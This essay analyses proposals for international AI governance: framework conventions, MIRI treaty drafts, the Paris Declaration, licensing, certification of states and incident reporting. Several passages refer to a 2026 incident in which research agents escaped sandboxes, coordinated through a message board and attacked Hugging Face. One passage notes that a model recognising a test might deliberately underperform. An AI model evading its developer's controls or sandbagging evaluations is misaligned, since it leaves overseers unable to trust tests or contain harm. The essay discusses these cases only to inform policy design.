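Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that states should examine every option, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested that an international institution might do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency do in their fields. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

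Singapore offered an idea to explore but no draft, so it has proposed no voting rule or condition for entry into force. The climate convention gives some sense of the likely pace. The General Assembly opened those negotiations in December 1990, and the convention took effect 39 months later. If the Assembly began work on AI in January 2027 and moved equally fast, the convention would take effect in the spring of 2030, and its detailed duties would come later. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, while Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold. Even at the slower rate, the computation needed would fall about 35-fold in 39 months.

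The General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, so a few states could not stop them from starting, the way they can in the weapons talks. But the majority cannot make any state join the resulting treaty. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Making a framework less empty

Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention on AI, with reservations. They fear that current politics would otherwise produce two rival sets of rules. The United States and its allies would focus on model safety, while states of the Global South, led or encouraged by China, would focus on sharing AI's benefits. A convention with vague but common duties could keep both groups in one system. It would also let governments wait for better evidence before settling the details.

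Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that framework conventions have weaknesses. Some governments would do no more than the minimum duties require, and protocols could take years. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's argument that needing a framework at all is a sign of political deadlock. If states cannot agree on specific duties now, it is not obvious why they would agree on them in a protocol soon afterwards.

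Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention that would contain detailed, verifiable duties wherever states already agree and leave the rest to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has this structure, with precise rules on transport and a later protocol on liability. Villalobos and Maas would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, possibly with deadlines, and make access to markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, depend on compliance. Making access conditional is similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and is probably the most useful thing to copy from the ozone case.

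The hybrid depends on how much states agree on, and the proposal looks too optimistic about that. Villalobos and Maas's possible "red lines" include a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, may be misaligned or are easy to misuse. Companies now sell agents that fit much of that description, and no government has suggested withdrawing them. States would be more likely to agree on a narrower starting point, such as reporting serious incidents.

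*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, offers a fuller design. The convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about the technology's future. The paper lists nine possible protocols, on subjects including access to AI, benefit sharing, public safety, concentration of power and military use. Access and benefit sharing would give a poorer country with no frontier developer something to gain from joining.

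The public safety protocol would come first, and it sorts AI into four tiers:

- Low-risk systems need no internationally coordinated regulation.
- Higher-risk systems need a licence, under safety standards that the parties share.
- Very high-risk systems may be built and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity are prohibited until adequate safety measures exist.

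The third tier is the boldest because it would take some of the most valuable research away from private companies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a council to make the main political decisions, a commission to give scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor how parties apply them, and a separate mechanism to settle disputes. The design combines two of the legal forms, a broad convention for all states and a demanding protocol that a core group could adopt first, with the aim of eventually applying it everywhere. Its success would depend a good deal on the council's voting rule, since states that join late will want to know whether the core group can always outvote them.

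### Two MIRI drafts and two ways of voting

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a core agreement with detailed duties. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, which could later admit others. The council would act only by consensus, so either country could block any proposal. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body, which would do the daily work under a Director-General. The council could invite other parties to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

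This gives two governments a great deal of power over everyone else. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. The veto also weakens checks on the two countries, because a challenge inspection (a short-notice search of a suspected site) needs the council's consensus, so China or the United States could refuse a search of its own laboratories. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns, but it doesn't guarantee the same to other parties.

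The arrangement lets the Director-General change the compute thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. MIRI's *Summary* adds that fundamental amendments need the council's consensus and that the parties would hold a review conference every three years.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, has the same compute thresholds but a very different governance structure. All parties sit in a conference with one vote each. They elect ten members of a fifteen-seat council, and the other five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. No member has a veto. Eight votes are enough to order a challenge inspection,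 even if the country concerned objects. If the council can't reach consensus on new thresholds within 24 hours, a simple majority of those voting decides. All parties share the budget, whereas in the other draft the council members pay for it.

The United States and China seem unlikely to accept the companion draft, because it would let eight other states send inspectors into their most secret laboratories. India and Brazil would probably accept the two-member council only under pressure. Scher and colleagues expect such pressure, and mention sanctions as well as benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. A workable compromise might be to require both a majority of the states with large AI developers and a majority of those without, similar to the separate majorities in the ozone protocol.

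MIRI describes its main draft as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later, so it would presumably take effect once the United States and China had both consented. Some deadlines in the companion draft run from entry into force, including the 120 days each party would have to find its large chip clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities.

MIRI does not expect states to adopt either text immediately. It suggests that the two powers first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not exist.

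### The Call for Control

The texts governments have signed so far are much lighter. On 21 September 2026, the day the UN's scientific panel released its brief on the Hugging Face incident, Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty states signed it: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

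The signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

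The statement's signatories asked states only to explore an institution and made no commitments themselves, so Garekar overstates it in describing it as a call for binding international oversight. The original signatories did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan or India. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes that France was also absent. Other leaders can still sign the statement.

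### The Paris Declaration

France hosted its own meeting seven weeks later, on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. The resulting text is a "call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a "declaration" in the Dutch version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

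The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted only six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but included a tenth company, Sakana AI. By either count, most states that had signed the Call for Control, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, did not sign in Paris.

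The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc notes that the text sets no shared limits on risk and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized it as too weak.

The commitments are more specific than those in September. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of findings. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build models that can be shut down, even during training and internal use. That would have covered the research model in the Hugging Face incident. Governments promised much less. Their only firm promise separate from the companies' was to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

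### Making the Paris text binding

Changing the title to "treaty" would not make the document a treaty, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its name. The states would have to show that they meant to bind themselves, usually by writing "shall" and adding a procedure for ratification. They would also have to replace each company promise with a duty on states to impose a rule at home. The table shows the main changes.

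| Paris text | What a binding version would need |
|---|---|
| Signatories are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluation and risk management | A definition of the models covered, a treaty body to adopt standards, and a date for applying them |
| They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | A list of required findings, a deadline, and a rule on who decides that something is sensitive |
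| They commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | A duty to name a national authority, and minimum standards that it must apply |
| Developers disclose known risks and support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | A legal right of access for qualified evaluators, with a short list of exceptions |
| Policy makers "recognize the need" for clear liability for large-scale damage, including across borders | A duty to pass liability laws, and rules on which courts hear a claim and who enforces the judgment |
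| Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control | A duty on states to require and test these mechanisms, and an authority with power to order their use |
| Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from models | A rule on what developers must do before releasing weights, since this clause contains no promise |
| Developers commit to work on clear internal governance with independent oversight | Minimum requirements in domestic law, with penalties |
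| Signatories "recognize the value of" better reporting of serious incidents and of exploring a cooperation mechanism | A definition of a serious incident, a deadline, and a named recipient |
| Policy makers commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | "Shall" in place of "commit", and domestic laws against retaliation |

The clause on safety standards has a large gap, although it sounds the strictest. If a country's authorities set no standards, its developers could comply without doing anything new. Minimum standards would close the gap but would be the hardest part to negotiate. The whistleblower clause needs the least work, because governments have already made that promise for themselves.

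To turn promises into a working treaty, the negotiators would then have to add conditions for entry into force, voting rules, a way to settle disputes, and procedures for amendment and withdrawal. The Paris text has none of these.

Membership would be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than drafting. Only three of the nine companies on the Dutch list, Cohere, Mistral AI and Synthesia, have their headquarters in a state that signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are American. If the nine states turned the declaration into a treaty, they could regulate what these four companies sell or do on their territory, but not control training in the United States. The companies' signatures make the declaration look broader than any treaty among the same governments would be.

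### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the scientific panel, and neither body can make binding rules. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, which the Assembly wants to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel may therefore describe how agents escape control, as it did in September, but it has no authority to license a model, demand a company's records or order a shutdown. Governments and others compare their approaches at the Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The work of both bodies excludes military AI.

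The UN's AI panel and its Dialogue on AI governance could help prepare a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, a few months before the General Assembly opened negotiations on the climate convention. The AI panel could likewise give negotiators a shared account of the risks, while the Dialogue could show which duties already have support. The Assembly would need to pass a separate resolution to begin formal talks.

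China proposed a different institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

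WAICO is well past the proposal stage. Unlike the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, it rests on an agreement meant to create an international organisation. The agreement has been signed, but that does not show that it is in force. WAICO's published aims are very general. They are to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims do not give it the power to license developers, collect incident reports or stop a training run.

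These lists partly show the split that Villalobos and Maas feared. China leads one group, and the other consists largely of American allies, though Kazakhstan signed both the Call for Control and the WAICO agreement. The United States has joined neither group. A UN framework convention would have to draw on both groups, and the United States would have to join before the convention's protocols could cover most frontier training.

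## Licensing of developers and systems

A licensing rule makes it illegal for a developer to train, use or release a covered system without a licence. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration contains such a rule, so drafters have to work mainly from researchers' proposals and the rules for other dangerous products.

People often use "licensing" loosely for weaker kinds of oversight. Under registration, a developer tells the authority what it is doing and can proceed without waiting for an answer. An auditor examines a company or a model and writes a report, but someone else has to decide how to respond. A certificate is a statement that a product, company or state meets a standard, and it has legal force only if a law requires it for some activity. In the Hugging Face case, registration would have put OpenAI's research models on a government list, and an audit might have found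 the package service that the sandboxes shared. A licence could have kept the cybersecurity tests from restarting on 7 July until the company could explain the message board.

Two papers did much to start the debate over licensing AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and a way to make developers comply, which might include licences to release frontier models and perhaps to develop them. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) examined the comparison with drug regulation. They used the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a product needs a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments with the product. For example, an American drug company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people and approval before selling it.

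Carpenter and Ezell doubted that this system would suit frontier AI without changes. The regulated product is hard to define because both the developer and its customers can keep changing a model. Several companies may share the work, and nobody can list the possible harms in advance.

### What a licence can cover

A training licence would come first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how one could develop from simple notification. At first, a company only tells its government about a planned frontier training run. Later, it must also submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Finally, the regulator must approve the run before it starts, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

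At that point, all the evidence about the model itself is a forecast, so even an honest application from OpenAI in the spring of 2026 would probably not have mentioned message boards.

A licence for internal use applies once the model exists and outsiders can test it, but before the company puts it to work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes something similar for one kind of use, a speed limit in American law on AI systems that improve their successors. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A fixed wait is easier to administer than a licence because nobody has to judge the model. But when the time is up, the company can go ahead, whatever it has learned, unless some other rule stops it.

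A release licence is most like the approval of a drug for sale. Belfield calls this stage a release gate. If independent tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Critics object that release licences come too late to prevent harm during training. The attack in the summer of 2026 supports them, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind it. A release licence still matters for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

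An operating licence would specify which tools an agent can use, how much money it can spend, how many copies can run and which actions need a person's approval. No authority could issue one for every agent, since a business can start thousands in an afternoon. Radio regulators handle a similar problem by letting anyone run a Wi-Fi router that stays within set power limits, while requiring a television station to have its own licence. An AI authority could likewise publish a general permission for ordinary agents and require an individual licence for large swarms, or for agents that can change critical systems.

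If negotiators could agree on only one of the four, internal use would probably be the best choice. The authority would have a real model to test and few applicants, and the licence would apply before the model could do much damage. A licence at that point would not prevent accidents during training, though, which is when OpenAI's agents first posted notes.

### National licences under common standards

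In the simplest international design, the treaty sets minimum standards and each party issues its own licences. A developer applies to the national authority where it plans to train, or where it has its headquarters if the chips are abroad. It submits a risk assessment and a security plan, then test results once it has a model to test. The national authority decides, and the developer can challenge a refusal in that country's courts. If the developer goes ahead after a refusal or breaks a licence condition, the authority can fine it or withdraw the licence, and cloud companies have to stop serving it.

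States give up very little if a developer's home authority issues the licence. Model weights and trade secrets stay with that authority, and a country that already regulates AI can adapt its own law. But some countries may offer easy licences to attract developers. Shipowners have long been able to register their vessels in countries with lax inspections, and other states responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. That remedy would only partly work for AI, because an importing state can test a finished model but can't see how the company ran the agents during training.

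Many national regulators would also lack the expertise to judge an application. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposed American framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The effectiveness of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing.

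The institute counts about five frontier developers, and Anthropic's three unreleased models from August to November 2026 suggest a pace of about nine a year. If all five developers kept up that pace, they would submit roughly 45 applications a year for internal use alone. At 60 days per review, the authority would have seven or eight open at any time. A well-funded agency could manage that, but few countries could hire enough people to do it, and hardly any would need to, because most have no frontier developer.

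The treaty also has to settle what happens when an authority doesn't answer an application in time. In American drug regulation, a company can begin human trials 30 days after it applies unless the FDA objects. A similar rule for AI would let an overloaded authority approve dangerous systems by doing nothing. Treating silence as refusal would also delay safe systems, but it is the better rule for the most capable models, partly because it would give developers a reason to lobby for a properly staffed regulator.

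### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification as a check on weak national regulators. An International AI Organisation would certify each state's regulation, and the state would regulate individual companies and models. Developers would still apply to their national authority for licences.

The state itself would apply to the international organisation for a certificate. It would have to show that its laws meet the common standards and that it enforces them. The evidence would presumably include the regulator's budget, staff and a sample of its decisions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that a certified state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state that was refused a certificate, or later stopped enforcing its rules,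 would therefore lose customers for its AI industry.

Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration oversees American airlines and also rates other countries' aviation regulators. When it downgraded Mexico's regulator in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, which gave them a strong interest in better regulation at home. The United States restored the top rating in September 2023.

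Trager and colleagues would restrict imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states. This restriction looked manageable in 2023 but could now apply to almost anything, such as a car whose engineers used a coding agent. A treaty could more easily restrict AI services and advanced chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas every item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has at least six manufacturers. A small group of exporting states could therefore run the scheme.

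The same concentration makes it hard to discipline the exporters. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, the other parties would have to stop buying American AI services, which many of their businesses need. American developers would still have access to American-designed chips. Certification is likely to work best on medium-sized states that want chips or customers and have no strong reason to resist. The two states that matter most would accept it only if they already wanted common rules.

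### Licences from a treaty body

A treaty body could also issue the licences itself, much as the main MIRI draft proposes for medium-sized training runs. The developer would apply to the treaty body and show it the planned run, the code and the security arrangements. The body's technical staff would examine them, and its council or director would decide. A refusal would apply in every country that is party to the treaty, so the developer could not seek a licence in another of them.

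The International Seabed Authority is one of the few treaty bodies with comparable powers. A company that wants to explore for minerals beneath the high seas needs a state to sponsor it. It then applies to the authority, whose technical commission reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to a council of states. The authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts. If a company breaks the terms of its contract, the authority can penalise it, and the sponsoring state may be liable if it failed to supervise the company properly.

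The International Seabed Authority regulates mining in international waters, but the United States never joined the treaty that created it. In April 2025 the American arm of The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, bypassed the authority by applying to the US government for permission to mine there. A frontier AI developer could bypass an international licensing body in the same way if its home state stayed outside the AI treaty.

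Central licensing has a clear advantage over national schemes because one expert staff could serve countries that can't build their own. But it would also put the industry's most sensitive files in one place, where thieves and foreign intelligence services would look for them. Large developers' home states would probably resist it for that reason alone. A treaty body might be better for licensing rare activities that no single state should approve alone, such as a training run far larger than any before it.

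### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues proposed their own design in March 2025, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. It relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. An international network of these institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

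- In model audits, an institute or another public body would look for dangerous abilities and deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These audits would take place at intervals during development, and the auditors would have some access to the model's inner workings.
- Security audits would check whether an attacker could steal the weights, the training data or the code.
- Governance audits would examine how the company assesses risk and whether its staff put safety first. Nuclear inspectors already do something like this by reading documents and interviewing employees at power plants.

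Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its development paused. Ideally, the rules would cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international research institute, whereas Cass-Beggs and colleagues would allow a joint international laboratory to build very high-risk systems.

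The governance audit might have helped most at OpenAI, where an auditor might have found the problem before 27 June by asking who had the authority to stop a test and what would make them use it.

This scheme is close to a licence but lacks a crucial part of one, a rule for when the institutes are unsure whether a model's risk is acceptable, as they often will be. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Yet states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. A binding text would have to choose one of these rules.

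The institutes in the network may also disagree. An institute may be able to run its most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. The American institute would then examine most frontier models, and the others would have little independent evidence to challenge its findings. American and British institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic together in 2024, which shows that two allies can share this work. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

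### What tests can prove

Licensing depends on tests, which can miss dangerous behaviour because no tester can think of every situation in which a model might cause harm. The UK institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions, for instance, is much easier than helping an amateur build a weapon. He therefore wants tests realistic enough to persuade a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. For agents, failing a test seems weaker evidence of safety, since a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly.

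Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. A developer could present this as a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set limit. In nuclear power, the American regulator's target for reactor core damage is a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for losing control of an AI system. Miotti and Wasil accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so a strict reading of the proposed rule would stop all frontier development.

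People who think a catastrophe is fairly likely may accept a rule that developers must prove a system safe before it is licensed. Others will want the regulator to prove danger first. An authority can partly avoid this choice by granting more freedom as evidence accumulates, as drug companies test a medicine on a few dozen people before testing it on thousands. The first licence might allow a model to run only in a sealed environment, and a later one might allow a small number of agents with internet access. Each stage would show how the system behaves in practice, but a failure could happen even at the sealed stage, since the agents that broke out at OpenAI were supposed to be in sandboxes.

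### One agent in three countries

Combining national licences with certification of the states that issue them seems the most workable approach. Sensitive evidence stays in the home country, while other countries get some assurance that its licensing authority does its job. Suppose Canada, Singapore and Kenya are all certified. A Canadian company trains a model in Canada and rents servers in Singapore, and a bank in Nairobi uses agents based on the model to check accounts and prepare payments.

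The company first applies to the Canadian authority for a training licence. The authority compares the planned compute with the treaty threshold, reviews the security plan and sets dates for tests during the run. Once the model exists, the company needs a second permission to use it for its own research. It then submits the full test results with its application for a release licence. If the authority grants the licence, it adds the approved version to the treaty body's register, along with a digital fingerprint of the weights and a summary of the conditions, while the detailed evidence stays in Canada.

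In Singapore, the cloud company checks the fingerprint before it loads the model. The Singaporean authority doesn't repeat the Canadian tests, but it inspects the data centre's security. In Nairobi, the bank's agents can move money, so a general permission is not enough. The Kenyan authority grants an operating licence for up to 200 agents. It requires a person to approve any payment above a set amount and forbids the bank from giving the agents administrator passwords.

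The table shows which authority would be responsible if something went wrong.

| Problem | Who should have prevented it | Authority that acts first |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have a hacking ability that the release tests missed | The developer and the Canadian authority | Canada, which suspends the release licence for all parties |
| A thief copies the weights from the data centre | The cloud company | Singapore |
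| The bank gives its agents an administrator password | The bank | Kenya |
| A contractor in Nairobi retrains the model and removes its safeguards | The contractor, who needed a new release licence | Kenya, which also tells Canada |
| Agents from many customers begin to share notes on the rented servers | Nobody, unless the treaty says so | Singapore, if the cloud company notices |

National licences work worst when agents run by different customers of one cloud company cooperate. Each customer might stay within its limit of 200 agents while thousands work together. Only the cloud company could see all of them, so the treaty should require the company to count them and look for unexpected communication between customers' systems.

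Kenya should also be able to suspend the agents within its territory without waiting for Canada, because countries that rely on another country's licence need a way to stop relying on it quickly. China and the European Union did this with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US regulator had certified after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. They grounded the aircraft after its second fatal crash, in March 2019, before the United States did.

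If Canada lost its certificate, the treaty could follow the Mexican precedent. The Nairobi bank could keep using its existing agents, but other parties would not recognise new Canadian licences until Canada had fixed the problem. An immediate ban would be stricter, but it would punish a bank that had done nothing wrong, and other countries might refuse to apply it.

A licence should not protect the company or the bank from claims for damage. Amodei holds that compliance with American AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The same principle would suit a treaty, because the authority will sometimes approve a system that turns out to be dangerous, and the developer will usually know more about it than the authority does.

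### American proposals and the charge of capture

Most frontier developers are American, so any licensing treaty would depend heavily on what American law allows. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for Congress. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. It would cover developers that have a model above a compute threshold and either more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

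A confidential draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress was much narrower. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the results.

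Such a law would be almost the reverse of a licence, because a model could go ahead unless the government proved it was extremely dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evaded their developer's controls but caused nowhere near that much harm. To block a similar model, officials would have to show something far worse was imminent.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft AI bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and that it was much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a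 safety backlash* that the company then promised to revise the draft.

Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than the draft. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, the speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. It would also let the government block risky training, which comes close to a training licence. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

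David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Licensing has often had this effect in other industries, because established firms can pay for lawyers and wait out long delays, and newcomers can't. Established firms also know the subject best, so they tend to help write the standards.

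The cost of applying matters less for AI than in most industries. Belfield expects it to be a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run, and a company below the threshold would pay nothing. Delay is a more serious concern, because a start-up with one model may not survive a six-month review, while a large company can sell its older models in the meantime. An authority could reduce the large company's advantage by setting firm deadlines for its own staff, offering free testing to small applicants and using public standards that no applicant helps write.

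The record so far suggests that capture could produce weak rules as easily as strict ones. The leaked draft would have limited the government's power to block Anthropic's own products. Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies, raises a broader objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September. Their support is consistent with capture, but also with believing the risk was real and not wanting to slow down alone. The best way to tell is to look at a proposal's details, especially who can say no and on what evidence.

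### The White House Accord

The United States also has a voluntary scheme. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

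On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By the end of the month, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord carries no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

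Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since an outside auditor may find problems that a company's staff have missed or grown used to. But the companies hire their own auditors, and nobody can refuse permission after a bad report. Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

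A treaty could still use much of what the accord creates. Auditors who have spent a year inside frontier companies would know what evidence to ask for, and a national authority could turn the January standards into licence conditions. That authority would also need to choose or approve the auditors and receive their reports directly. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered making the framework binding. To create a licence, Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law that prohibits covered activities without permission and names the official who can refuse it.

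## Incident reporting between states

When a licensed AI system turns out to be dangerous, the countries that relied on the licence need to know. No AI treaty yet sets a deadline for one state to report an incident to another. The Paris Declaration's signatories only recognised the value of better reporting. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published no rules for it.

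### Incidents, near misses and emergencies

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) shows that other definitions combine the two. The AI Incident Database, for example, also counts events that nearly caused harm.

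For a treaty on autonomous AI, a serious incident is an event that causes grave harm or a breach of control. The EU AI Act's definition requires harm: a death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. Most categories of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 also require death, injury or other harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

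The Hugging Face break-in probably did not meet the EU definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. California's deception category might have covered it, but the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold apparently excluded it. A treaty that counted any breach of control as a serious incident would have covered it without requiring proof of injury.

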